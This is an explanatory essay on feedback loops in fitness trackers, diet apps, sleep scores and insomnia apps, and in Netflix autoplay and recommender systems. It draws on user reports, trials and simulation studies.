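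Much of the rise may have been the watch adjusting to how active Bower already was. He wrote that he had often lapped the first goal twice, burning at least 1,900 calories on those days, which is more than the 1,840-calorie goal he finally failed to meet. He could evidently reach that goal on a good day but not every day. Since he did not report his weekly totals, it is impossible to tell how much extra exercise the rising goals produced.

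This was one person using early software, and he had decided in advance to accept everything it suggested. The final reduction shows that the loop could correct itself, but only after he had failed, and the new goal was still 75% above the first. One reader replied that the watch was supposed to take people to their personal limit. That is reasonable for an occasional fitness test, but someone whose daily goal is set at their limit will miss it when they are tired.

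Other users' goals settled sooner. Another of Bower's readers accepted a rise from 400 to 500 calories, refused the next suggestion of 800, and stayed at 500. In the MacRumors forum thread *How are move and exercise goals initially set on Apple Watch*, Roadster Lewis recalled a goal that rose every week in 2017, settled at around 500 calories, and dropped a little in 2020 after Lewis switched to working from home.

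Apple still says only that the suggestions depend on previous performance. Its guide to watchOS 7, the 2020 watch software, used the same wording, though the calculation may have changed since. Users now have more ways to interrupt a rise in their goals. MacRumors' *watchOS 11 Lets You Schedule Activity Goals for Each Day* (2024) reported that the software would allow a different goal for each day of the week and a pause for rest. The pause can last up to 90 days without breaking a streak of awards.

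### Taking the watch off

Apple also sets monthly challenges, and users' accounts suggest that these follow recent activity too. In *Apple Watch Monthly Challenges*, on Apple's support forum, Karenrooke (2021) reported burning 19,385 calories one month and receiving a target of 20,400 for the next, an increase of 5.2%. Twelve such increases in a row would raise the target by about 85%, but in practice the challenges vary too much to compound this steadily. Karenrooke's previous three were to reach an exercise goal eight times, close all the activity rings eleven times and double the Move goal eleven times.

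Someone who replied to Karenrooke said they kept the challenges manageable by taking the watch off once they had reached their exercise goals for the day, and that they had not had an impossible challenge for a very long time. By this account, the user left some activity unrecorded to avoid harder targets, and the incomplete record then led the watch to set easier ones. That meets both parts of the test for a feedback loop, although the only evidence is one person's description. The same reply appeared almost word for word in another thread five months later, so the two posts should count as one account.

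In *Apple monthly fitness challenges*, LellyJegs (2022) complained of being set 90 minutes of activity a day in December and more than 1,300 calories a day in January, with no rest days. In *Change monthly challenges difficulty on Apple Watch for seniors*, NH-ptown (2025), who was 76 and had a very low body mass index, found that the challenges had become unhealthy. Another user suggested taking it slower for a couple of weeks to make the challenges easier.

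Slowing down is harder for someone with a streak to protect. In iMore's *Hey Apple Watch, can you give it a rest?*, Christine Romero-Chan wrote in 2021 that she had completed every monthly challenge for a year and met her daily Move goal for 825 days. She was more than 16 weeks pregnant, had pain in her legs and feet, and had barely managed April's challenge to cover 113 miles. If a target falls only after the user misses it, rewarding unbroken streaks discourages the misses that would lower it.

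Some users complain instead that their targets became too easy. Tannhäuser (2023), in *Monthly challenge became lame*, describes one monthly challenge that required walking 250 km and a later one that required only eight indoor cycling sessions of at least five minutes. Apple may have changed its rule, or this user may have become less active. None of these users published a full activity record, and satisfied users have little reason to post.

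### What Garmin owners worked out

Garmin devices can set a step goal automatically, though owners can replace it with their own. Garmin gives no formula for the automatic goal, and several owners have tried to infer it. In *How does auto goal work?*, the owner of a new Vivofit 3 reported that the goal had risen from 5,000 steps to 14,000 in three weeks. Another owner worked out from personal records that the goal could rise by at most 6% a day below 7,500 steps, 4% between 7,500 and 10,000, and 2% above that.

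These limits do not match the first owner's account. Even if it rose by the maximum every day, a goal of 5,000 would reach only about 11,600 after three weeks. The rule probably differs between models, or one of the two accounts is inaccurate.

Whatever the exact formula, a diligent walker's goal can climb a long way. One owner, replying to Ahmed in *Step goal should be changed*, said their goal had reached nearly 20,000 steps after they met it for 259 days. At the owner's stated pace of nine minutes per thousand steps, that is about three hours of walking a day. The owner then fixed the goal at 15,000 by hand. The goal may have a ceiling, but the only figure comes from a user whose goal never went above 30,000.

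Goals usually fall when users miss them. A contributor to *step goal logic* saw one drop from about 16,000 steps to 12,710 in two weeks of missed targets. In *The Garmin goal steps algorithm is absurd*, an owner complained that the goal had dropped by 4% in a week when they averaged 17% above it, apparently because they had missed it on a couple of consecutive days. But the owner of a Forerunner 235 reported in *Daily steps automatic goal never decreasing* that missing the target no longer lowered it. If so, the goal could rise but not fall, whether by design or by mistake.

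Publishing the formulas might also help users commit to their goals. In two surveys, Wozniak, de Graaf and Niess (2020) found that people were more committed to a suggested step goal when they knew how the software had calculated it.

### Trials of adaptive goals

In controlled trials, goals that adapt to the user have often worked better than fixed ones, but most of the rules tested were gentler than a ratchet. *An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) ranked each person's last nine daily step counts from lowest to highest and used the 60th percentile, the sixth count, as the next day's goal. In the paper's example, the counts range from 1,000 to 11,000 and the goal is 5,700.

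If that person then walks exactly 5,700 steps every day, the sixth value remains 5,700 and the goal doesn't change. The goal rises only if they exceed it on at least four days out of nine, and it falls after a run of inactive days. Under the 5% rule, by contrast, just meeting the goal raises it every time.

The trial lasted six months and involved 20 inactive, overweight adults. Those with adaptive goals increased their walking by 2,728 steps a day, compared with 1,598 for those with a fixed goal of 10,000. But the adaptive group also received praise and a dollar for each goal they met, while the others received monthly payments for uploading their data. Either the goals or the rewards could have caused the difference.

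*Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives* (Adams, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) tested each method separately in a four-month trial with 96 people. Immediate rewards added 746 steps a day compared with delayed ones. Averaged over the whole trial, fixed goals increased walking by 2,630 steps a day and adaptive goals by 2,149, though the difference could have been due to chance. However, walking declined less than half as fast in the adaptive group. The researchers concluded that adaptive goals had outperformed fixed ones, but a straight-line calculation from their figures puts the adaptive group only about 100 steps a day ahead at the end of the trial.

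A larger trial gives firmer support. *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022) followed 512 adults for a year. The odds that someone did at least one bout of brisk activity on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with fixed ones. Adaptive goals seem to have had less effect on how long people exercised on the days they were active. People given both adaptive goals and immediate rewards added 16.52 minutes a day, almost the same as the 16.54 minutes added by everyone given immediate rewards.

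A more ambitious approach models how each person responds to goals. In *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018) tested an app called CalFit on 64 university employees for ten weeks. The app used each person's past steps and goals to predict how they would react to future goals, including how success now might make later success more likely. It chose the goals it predicted would produce the most walking. Daily steps fell by 390 in the group given these personalized goals and by 1,350 in the group given a fixed goal of 10,000. The 960-step difference is uncertain, with a plausible range of 90 to 1,830. Both groups declined partly because the app was already encouraging them to walk during the baseline week.

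Even a goal below a person's usual activity may help. Liu and colleagues studied a Dutch health app with a default goal of 2,000 steps a day. Among users who wanted a different goal, 236 let an algorithm choose it and 230 set their own. The algorithm kept goals between 2,000 and 8,000 steps, and for most users it picked a value just below their median for the previous four weeks. Users with algorithm-chosen goals walked 4,315 more steps a week than similar users with the default goal, and those who set their own walked 3,793 more. The algorithm's goals helped people with low and medium activity but had no clear effect on the most active. Users chose their own group, so those who changed their goal may have been more motivated to begin with. The study also lasted only four weeks and calculated each goal once, so it could not show whether repeated updates would keep raising the goal.

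The largest recent trial adapted messages but not goals. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 7,711 Fitbit users. After two months, users whose messages an algorithm chose were walking 210 more steps a day than those who received none, but not significantly more than those who received messages at random. The algorithm measured success against each person's walking in the month before the study, so a good week did not raise the standard for the next one.

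Steeper increases may not even produce more exercise. *Effects of Communicating Genetic Risk of Type 2 Diabetes and Wearable Technologies*, a trial protocol, cites research by Chapman and colleagues in which goals 50% above people's usual step count led to no more walking than goals 10% above it. The app in *MoveMentor*, another trial protocol, stops raising the daily goal once it reaches a long-term target the user helped set, and gradually lowers the daily goal if the user keeps missing it. Success with rules like these is a good argument for adaptive goals, but it doesn't show that Apple's or Garmin's undisclosed rules are equally safe.

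### Calorie targets that fall

A diet app can make the opposite mistake and ask for too little. MacroFactor, for example, estimates how much energy a person burns from the food they log and changes in their weight. It treats a pound of body weight as 3,500 calories, so losing a pound a week implies eating 500 calories a day less than the body uses. The estimate is then

energy burned = food logged + daily deficit implied by weight loss.

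MacroFactor's *Do I Need to Log Everything I Eat and Drink* describes someone who burns 2,500 calories a day and wants to lose a pound a week. The app sets a target of 2,000 calories. The person logs 2,000 but actually eats 2,200, because they don't log things like coffee creamer. They lose weight too slowly, so the app lowers the target until they are logging 1,800 and eating 2,000. The app's estimate of the calories they burn is now 200 too low, but they are losing a pound a week as planned. The error doesn't grow because the app also uses their weight, which doesn't depend on what they log.

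The outcome is worse if the unlogged food is part of the target instead of an addition to it. Suppose a woman with the same needs eats exactly what the app recommends, but on two days a week forgets to log dinner, which is half her food for the day. At first she eats 2,000 calories a day and logs an average of 1,714. She loses a pound a week, so the app calculates that she burns only 2,214 calories a day and lowers her target to 1,714. She eats that amount but still forgets to log dinner twice a week. The target soon settles at 1,750, which is 250 calories too low, and she loses a pound and a half a week.

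By then the app predicts her weight perfectly. Its records show her eating 1,500 calories and burning 2,250, and the resulting deficit of 750 matches her real one. As with the thermostat that correctly predicted an overheated room, the accurate prediction hides the mistake. The target would keep falling only if each calorie the app cut from her target led her to leave at least one more calorie out of the log.

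This is a simplified version of the app's calculation. MacroFactor warns users that occasionally failing to log dinner can cause problems, and the app tries to flag partly logged days at a weekly check-in. In an analysis of 748 new users, MacroFactor found that after three or four weeks its typical error in predicting a month's weight change was about 1.15 pounds, compared with 2.6 to 3.1 pounds for a standard formula. But the company excluded people with more than five days that looked partly logged, who are the users most likely to receive too low a target. The example shows only a possible harm, because neither MacroFactor's help page nor its analysis reports anyone harmed in this way.

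Logging food by photograph could create a similar risk. epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026) summarises a US National Institutes of Health test in which four popular apps missed about a third of the calories in carefully weighed meals. If an adaptive app based its targets on such records, and the missing share stayed constant, a woman who needed 2,000 calories a day could eat that much while meeting a displayed target of 1,333. But if she then began weighing her food and kept to the same target, she would eat only 1,333 calories a day until the app adjusted it.

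## Sleep scores that change how people sleep

A diet app can check its food records against the bathroom scale, but a sleep tracker has no comparable check at home. A watch infers sleep from signals measured at the wrist. The standard method of measuring sleep, polysomnography, uses electrodes to record brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, and normally requires a night in a laboratory.

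Most trackers estimate sleep with two sensors, as *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* explains. An accelerometer measures movement, which decreases when people fall asleep and even more in deep sleep. An optical sensor measures the pulse from the light that the skin absorbs and reflects. As people fall asleep, their heart rate drops and the intervals between beats vary more. The manufacturer's software combines these signals to estimate when the wearer was asleep and in which stage.

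A sleep score combines several estimates into one number, often out of 100. Besides duration and interruptions, it can include sleep efficiency, the time asleep divided by the time in bed. In *Scientists Discover a Serious Problem With Sleep Trackers*, Cassella (2026) reports on a review that found wrist trackers can measure how long people sleep but may miss what makes them feel rested.

### Lying still looks like sleep

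Trackers often count quiet wakefulness as sleep. Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, tested 62 adults, who each spent one night in a Belgian sleep laboratory wearing two to four of the devices. All six devices correctly identified more than 90% of the time people were asleep, but only 29 to 52% of the time they were awake. People wearing the Garmin Vivosmart 4 were awake for an average of 42 minutes after first falling asleep, but the device recorded only 4 minutes. The Apple Watch Series 8 did better, recording an average of 37 minutes for people who were awake for 58.

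As a result, all six devices overstated sleep efficiency, by 2 to 10 percentage points. The study calculated efficiency from the moment people fell asleep, so these figures leave out time spent awake beforehand. Data were missing or incomplete for 15 of the 35 people who wore the Apple Watch. Most participants were men and some had suspected sleep apnoea, so the devices may perform somewhat differently on a typical owner at home.

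Some other trackers detect wakefulness better. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that the third-generation Oura ring detected about 74% of wakefulness but identified the correct sleep stage only 53% of the time. *Evaluation of a Contactless Sleep Monitoring Device for Sleep Stage Detection* found that the Withings Sleep Analyzer detected 73% of wakefulness in a home test of 117 healthy people.

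In *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring*, a wrist device and a radar device agreed closely on average, but their estimates of one night's sleep could differ by more than an hour in either direction. A drop in the score from one morning to the next may therefore not reflect worse sleep.

### How one poor score could lead to another

Suppose a woman spends eight hours in bed and sleeps for seven of them, a sleep efficiency of 87.5%. Her tracker gives her a disappointing score, so she goes to bed earlier and gets up later. She now spends nine and a half hours in bed but still sleeps for seven, and her efficiency falls to 74%. If she also loses half an hour of sleep worrying about the score, her efficiency falls to 68%. Her next score is worse, so she goes to bed earlier still.

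This would be positive feedback, but the loop could break at any step. She might ignore the score. If she was short of sleep, she might sleep longer in the extra time, which would do her good. The tracker might also not detect that she was lying awake. The table compares her real sleep with what a watch would record if it correctly identified 95% of her sleep and 40% of her wakefulness. Both rates are within the range that Schyvens and colleagues found.

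| | 8 hours in bed | 9.5 hours in bed |
|---|---|---|
| Real sleep | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| Real efficiency | 87.5% | 74% |
| Recorded sleep | 7.25 hours | 8.15 hours |
| Recorded efficiency | 91% | 86% |

The watch records almost an hour of extra sleep that she didn't get. The effect on her score depends on how the manufacturer weighs duration against efficiency. Suppose the score gives up to 50 points for duration, with full marks at eight hours, and up to 50 for efficiency. The longer night would lower her score from 87.5 to about 81 on a perfectly accurate tracker, but raise it from about 91 to 93 on this watch. On a tracker that detected 74% of her wakefulness, her score would fall from about 86 to 84.

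The watch's error therefore breaks the loop in which one bad score leads to another, but the result may be no better, because she gets a higher score for lying awake in bed and has no reason to stop.

### Orthosomnia

The best-known cases fit this second pattern at least as well as the first. In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) coined that word for a perfectionist pursuit of ideal sleep and described three patients. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* reports that all three spent more and more time in bed to try to raise the tracker's total. The researchers thought this may have made the patients' insomnia worse, according to Tech.co, a technology news site.

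One patient, a 39-year-old man called Mr. R, received a tracker from his girlfriend and set himself the goal of at least eight hours' sleep every night. Suppose he wore the watch from the table and slept for seven hours however long he stayed in bed. Once he had spent nine and a quarter hours in bed, more than two of them awake, the watch would show eight hours of sleep and he would appear to have met his goal.

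Ms. B, aged 27, spent a night in a laboratory, where the recording showed plenty of deep sleep. She asked why, in that case, her Fitbit reported that she was sleeping poorly. The third patient, a 69-year-old man, benefited from his tracker in one respect, because it helped him get a diagnosis of sleep apnoea and come off sleep medication.

These cases document only half of a feedback loop. The trackers led the patients to stay in bed longer, but the published accounts do not cover how the extra time affected later scores. All three patients were already in treatment for sleep problems, so the cases show that a tracker can have this effect but not how often it does.

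In *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 523 adults, mostly women, with a median age of 21, to estimate how common orthosomnia is. Respondents counted as having it if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored above a threshold on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. Depending on the threshold, 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% of respondents met these criteria.

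The highest figure is not a convincing measure of harm from trackers. Its threshold was a worry score of 30, the median among people who did not use a tracker, so at least half of them also met it. The stricter thresholds are more convincing, but the definition still required only that a person have a tracker, insomnia and worry at the same time. Someone who bought a tracker because of years of bad sleep would count as a case even if the tracker had made no difference.

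Later work ties orthosomnia less closely to trackers. In *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia*, Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues (2025) gave a questionnaire to 994 people in Britain. Answers about letting sleep interfere with the rest of life had a correlation of 0.60 with answers about rigid sleep habits, but the two had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.36 with answers about tracking. In the editorial *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) likewise suggests that the problem may extend beyond wearable devices to perfectionism and trying too hard to sleep.

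Most users seem to fare better than the three patients. *Sleep in the age of technology*, a 2026 survey, found that sleep app users reported good effects more often than bad ones. But trackers are so common that even a low rate of harm would affect many people. In *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a survey of 1,200 Canadians, 19.3% monitored their sleep with a wearable device.

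### Experiments with false scores

Researchers have given people false sleep scores to find out whether a score itself has any effect. In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) told students that a new technique could measure their REM sleep, the stage most associated with dreaming, from the night before. They attached the students to a machine that displayed their brainwaves, pretended to calculate a result, and told each student at random that REM had made up either 16.2% or 28.7% of their sleep. The students had just learned that less than 20% was bad for learning and memory.

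The students then listened to a series of numbers and had to keep adding the last two together. In the first experiment, which had 50 participants, those with the bad result got 22 answers right out of 50, compared with 35 for those with the good result. How well the students thought they had slept made no difference.

The experimenter in that test knew which result each student had received and could have influenced the students without meaning to. In a second experiment, a different person gave the tests without knowing this. Students with the good result still did better on the adding test, but the gap fell from about 13 answers to 6. They also thought of more words beginning with a given letter, 51 compared with 44, but the groups did not differ significantly on two other tests.

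People with insomnia may feel worse after a bad sleep score without performing worse. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia watches that showed a false result, good or bad, when they got up. By evening, those shown a bad result felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert and 0.55 standard deviations sleepier than those shown a good one. These differences are fairly large for a single message, but the two groups did about equally well on a computerised vigilance test.

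A bad score can also change what people do during the day. Semler and Harvey (2005), in *Misperception of sleep can adversely affect daytime functioning in insomnia*, gave each of 22 people with insomnia a mix of good and bad false scores over three mornings. After bad scores, they had more negative thoughts, felt sleepier, and did more to cope with supposed tiredness. The questionnaire's examples of coping included napping, cancelling social plans and exercising less. A long nap could make it harder to fall asleep that night, so the effect of one score would carry into the next.

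Semler and Harvey measured sleep with a wrist device and found no difference between nights with good and bad scores. However, they seem to have compared the nights the scores described, not the nights that followed. This shows that real differences in sleep did not cause the bad days, but not whether the bad days led to worse sleep.

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested whether a false sleep score affects the nights that follow. Healthy sleepers kept a diary for a week, received a false score of either 22 or 92 out of 100, and kept the diary for another week. Among the 46 people with complete data, the low score had no significant effect on worry at bedtime, time in bed or sleep. Average sleep in the low-score group rose slightly, from 455 to 463 minutes.

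This is the most direct evidence against the loop, but it comes from one score and a small sample. The participants also may not have been healthy sleepers. They averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire where a score above 5 indicates a sleep problem, and Semler and Harvey's participants with insomnia averaged only slightly higher, at 9.6. The study also relied on people's own estimates of their sleep, and unlike Mr. R, none of them were trying to improve a score.

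Together, the experiments give good evidence that a score can change how people feel, weaker evidence that it can change how they perform, and none that it changes their sleep. Similarly, in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of placebo versus no treatment*, Yeung, Sharpe and colleagues (2018) found that placebo treatments for insomnia improved people's perceived symptoms but not the measured time they took to fall asleep, though few studies had measured it.

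None of these experiments followed a full loop over many nights. To do that, researchers would have to show people scores for weeks, measure their sleep independently of the tracker, and check whether bad scores led to more time in bed and then to worse scores. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, a 2023 trial, gave people with insomnia symptoms real data from a Fitbit and a headband for five weeks. But it also gave them guidance on interpreting the data, which could prevent the reaction that drives the loop.

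### An app that shortens the night

Digital treatments for insomnia can instead use sleep efficiency to reduce the time people spend in bed. They usually deliver cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which includes sleep restriction. The user keeps a sleep diary, and the app sets a limit on time in bed, known as the sleep window.

In a common version of the rule, the window starts at the average time the person reports sleeping. After each week, the app adds 15 minutes if efficiency was at least 85% and takes away 15 minutes if it was lower. The woman who slept seven hours out of nine and a half would start with a seven-hour window. She might sleep less than that at first, but being awake longer would make her sleepier at bedtime, so she should fall asleep faster and wake less often. As her efficiency improved, the window would grow. If she kept sleeping seven hours a night, it would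 settle at around eight and a quarter hours, where her efficiency would be about 85%.

When sleep efficiency is low, a worried tracker owner spends longer in bed, which lowers it further, but the app shortens its user's time in bed, which raises it. The app also relaxes its limit on time in bed when the user succeeds, whereas the fitness goals became harder after each success.

*Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 review, cites a meta-analysis of ten studies, six of them randomised, in which the full treatment, delivered online, reduced insomnia symptoms. In three randomised trials, people who received it also slept longer. Because the treatment combines several techniques, these results do not show how much of the benefit came from the rule about time in bed.

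Efficiency alone would be a poor measure of success. If someone sleeps for six hours and cuts their time in bed from eight hours to seven, their efficiency rises from 75% to 86% without extra sleep. *Validating the Efficacy of a Mobile Digital Therapeutic for Insomnia (WELT-I)*, a 2025 trial, used efficiency as its main outcome but also measured total sleep and sleep quality. Its control group used a sham app that gave general sleep advice, which helps separate the treatment's effect from the effect of simply using an app.

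The correction depends on reasonably accurate data. *Novel psychotherapies for insomnia*, a 2025 review, recommends adjusting the window according to a sleep diary rather than a tracker, because insomnia is a problem with how people experience their sleep. Tracker errors are another reason to use a diary. The watch in the table would record an efficiency of 86% for the woman's nine and a half hours in bed, so the app would add 15 minutes to her time in bed instead of reducing it.

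Diaries can lead to the opposite mistake, because many people with insomnia underestimate how long they sleep. The gap was modest among Semler and Harvey's participants, who estimated that they typically slept 6.8 hours, while the wrist device recorded about 7.3 hours during the experiment. A half-hour error would do little harm, because someone who slept through a seven-hour window would still report a sleep efficiency of 93%.

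A larger error could make the window shrink repeatedly. Suppose the woman always reports an hour and a half less sleep than she gets. She sleeps seven hours but reports five and a half, so the app starts her with a window of five and a half hours. Even if she sleeps through all of it, she reports four hours, an efficiency of 73%. The app cuts the window to five and a quarter hours, and her reported efficiency falls to 71%. Every cut makes the next one more likely, although she is asleep the whole time she is in bed.

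The rule could also shorten the sleep window too much if something other than excess time in bed, such as sleep apnoea or a baby, keeps waking the user. Therapists therefore set a minimum window, often about five hours, and take particular care with people for whom sleepiness is dangerous, such as professional drivers. Even with a five-hour minimum, someone who needs seven hours of sleep could lose two hours a night until somebody notices that the diary is wrong.

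## Autoplay and the measure of time watched

A video service can log to the second how long each programme played, but the log does not show whether anyone was watching. If a viewer falls asleep and the next episode starts automatically, the service logs that episode as played in full.

Autoplay and recommender systems are separate features that both shape the record of time watched, though people often treat them as one. Autoplay is a default setting that does not need to learn anything. On Netflix, it usually starts the next episode of the same series. A recommender system learns from what people watched before, and it can work without autoplay, on a page of titles where nothing plays until somebody picks one. The two are hardest to separate in short-video apps such as TikTok, where the recommender picks every video in the feed and each one starts playing as soon as it appears.

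### Minutes that nobody chose

Autoplay can skew a recommender's results if every minute played counts as a sign of interest. Suppose a woman likes comedies and nature films equally and picks at random from the titles on her screen. She watches either kind for an hour. Playback stops after a nature film, but after a comedy, autoplay runs for another half-hour while she washes up. Each week, the service gives each genre a share of the screen equal to its share of the minutes played the week before.

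In the first week, the two genres get equal space on the screen. Each comedy adds 90 minutes to the record and each nature film adds 60, so in the second week comedies get 60% of the space. She then picks comedies 60% of the time, and their share rises to 69%, then 77%. After ten updates, it is 98%. The ratio of comedies to nature films grows by half every week, although her taste has not changed.

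The loop settles if she does not depend entirely on the screen. If she searches herself half the time and picks each genre equally often, comedies level off at about 69% of the screen. If the service counted only the minutes she chose, their share would stay at 50%.

Ignoring all autoplayed time would cause a different error, because many people sit down to watch three episodes and are glad not to reach for the remote. The log looks the same whether someone is happily watching or nobody is there, just as an untouched lamp switch could mean that someone likes the light or has given up adjusting it.

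### Netflix with autoplay switched off

Schaffner and colleagues (2024) measured the effects of Netflix's default autoplay setting in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 76 adults in the United States who watched Netflix at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned 38 to turn it off and 38 to keep it on.

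Netflix normally starts the next item after five seconds if the viewer does nothing. With autoplay off, the button for the next episode still appears, but nothing plays until somebody presses it. The setting applies to the whole account, so changing it in a web browser also changed it on the smart televisions that 92% of the participants typically used. A browser extension checked that they left the setting alone.

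After 10 to 17 days, the participants requested their data from Netflix, as privacy laws allow, and sent the researchers the viewing history from their own profiles. These records covered what had played during the study and in the six months before it, without relying on anyone's memory. The researchers counted items less than ten minutes apart as one session.

| Measure | Average before the study | Effect of switching autoplay off |
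|---|---|---|
| Time watched per day | About 50 minutes | 21.0 minutes less |
| Length of a session | 55.9 minutes | 17.6 minutes shorter |
| Gap between items in a session | About 1 minute | 24.4 seconds longer |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

The 21 minutes is a difference between the groups, not a fall in viewing from 50 minutes to 29. Both groups watched more than before, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the increase was smaller in the group without autoplay. The change in session length is easier to interpret. Sessions stayed about the same length with autoplay and became shorter without it. People seem to have returned to Netflix about as often as before, so they watched less mainly because they stopped sooner.

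Schaffner and colleagues compared the study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length to judge whether chance could explain the differences. These periods overlapped heavily because their start dates were only one day apart. Six months contains only about sixteen separate eleven-day periods, so the results are less certain than they would be with 164 independent periods.

The researchers also acknowledge that they measured how long Netflix played, not how long people watched. Several participants said they used it as background noise or to relax and fall asleep, so some of the 21 minutes may have played while they were asleep or out of the room. If so, turning autoplay off reduced viewing by less than the figure suggests, but it removed the playback most likely to mislead a recommender.

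Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, and 84% thought they watched a reasonable amount. 62% did not like the idea of programmes continuing automatically, even though all of them had autoplay on. After the study, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, a third planned to leave it off, and 13% were undecided. One participant wanted to stay comfortably in bed without looking for the remote. Another said that having to press a button made it obvious how many episodes had played.

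They gave these answers without knowing the results, so those who wanted autoplay back had not weighed its convenience against 21 extra minutes of viewing a day. Some might have wanted it even if they had known, and the study did not measure whether people regretted the extra time.

Schaffner and colleagues also did not measure a feedback loop. They did not record which titles Netflix recommended to each group, or whether the recommendations changed once autoplay stopped adding minutes. Series made up 86% of viewing time, and playing the next episode does not require a recommender.

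The closest evidence is about trailers and other promotional clips, which Netflix often plays automatically. Participants had already seen a clip for 60% of the new titles they started. The clips may have persuaded them to watch, but Netflix also plays a clip when someone hovers over a title, so in some cases participants were probably interested before they saw it.

A service could test the whole loop by leaving autoplay on for everyone and randomly varying whether its recommender counted autoplayed minutes. If the two groups got different recommendations and then began choosing different things by hand, the experiment would show both halves of the loop. An outside researcher with a browser extension could not easily run this experiment.

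### When exposure changes interest

The woman in the comedy example kept the same taste throughout. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what can happen if exposure changes taste as well. They call this change in the viewer an echo chamber, and the recommender's narrow selection of items a filter bubble. The comedy example has only a filter bubble.

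In their model, a number μ represents a viewer's interest in an item or a whole category. It is positive if she is interested and negative if she is not. In their simulations, the probability that she clicks on a recommended item is

1/(1 + e^(−μ)),

which is 50% when μ = 0, 73% when μ = 1 and 95% when μ = 3. A click raises her interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ.

Each time the item appears, her interest therefore changes on average by δ times the difference between the probability of a click and the probability of no click. With δ = 0.01 and μ = 1, this is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.005. At μ = 3 it is about 0.009, because she clicks almost every time. Interest grows faster as it gets stronger, and on the average path it takes about 280 showings to go from 1 to 3. If it starts at −1, it falls in the same way, and if it starts at zero, the direction is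 random.

Jiang and colleagues call a viewer's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they began. The distance between her current and original interests, D, is measured across all items together.

- With weak degeneracy, D eventually exceeds any limit, however large, but interests may return to normal in between.
- With strong degeneracy, D grows beyond every limit and does not come back.

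Interest in an item that keeps appearing is provably weakly degenerate under mild conditions. Interest above some level must always have some chance of rising further, and interest below that level must always have some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step is limited in size and that extreme interests move outwards by at least some fixed amount on average.

Weak degeneracy is less alarming than it sounds, because even a viewer whose interests nearly always return to normal can meet the definition. Chance events will eventually push her interests past any limit, but that might take far longer than a human life. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by a rabbit hole.

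A simpler version of the model has the same form as the thermostat equation:

next μ = (1 + k)·μ + b.

Here 1 + k is the loop gain and *b* is a constant push. With b = 0, interest doubles in about 14 showings if k = 0.05 and halves in about 14 if k = −0.05.

### Which recommenders speed it up

Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders, each of which chose five items at a time from a catalogue of 100, for 5,000 rounds.

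| Recommender | What it shows | Speed at which interests became extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The items with the highest δ | Fastest |
| Oracle | The items that interest the viewer most at the moment | Second |
| Thompson sampling | The items that look best after a random draw reflecting its uncertainty | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Items it has never shown, then those that might plausibly get the most clicks | Fourth |
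| Random | Any five items | Slowest |

With every recommender except the random one, both the items on offer and the viewer's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five. More accurate information about the viewer sped this up. The Oracle had perfect information about her interests, and it strengthened them by showing her what she already liked. The Optimal Oracle narrowed them faster still and got the most clicks in the long run, so a company that judged recommenders by clicks would rate it the best of the five.

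When the researchers added small errors to the Oracle's estimates, the viewer's interests became extreme faster, because the errors led the Oracle to items that the viewer could become more attached to. Larger errors slowed the process again. With a bigger catalogue, interests became extreme more slowly under the random recommender and the two that explored, but faster under both Oracles, which had more items to exploit.

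Interest in an item cannot run away if the item appears only a limited number of times. A recommender that never stops must show at least one item in a fixed catalogue an unlimited number of times, so Jiang and colleagues let the catalogue grow. Steady growth stopped the runaway under Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough for the random recommender and very nearly enough for the upper confidence bound. Both Oracles produced extreme interests at every rate of growth the researchers tried.

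The new videos that a real service constantly adds may protect viewers less than the simulation suggests. If a viewer is interested in a topic such as weight loss, rather than in particular videos, a thousand new videos about weight loss count as one item shown repeatedly. To protect that viewer, the service would have to add videos on new topics and recommend them.

The simulations used invented viewers, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a real person's interests directly. They assumed that interest in one item does not affect interest in another. The model shows how a viewer's interests could run away, but it provides no evidence that δ is positive for any real person on any topic.

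### Boredom and self-restraint

δ is probably negative for many things. People tire of songs they hear too often, and in the boredom model of Dean and colleagues, dull videos shorten a viewer's attention span. If each click lowers interest, the feedback is negative and interest drifts back towards zero.

The simulations by Jiang and colleagues already include boredom, although they do not describe it that way. They drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click made the viewer less interested. They write that interest in every item becomes extreme, but their theorem on strong degeneracy applies only to items with a positive δ.

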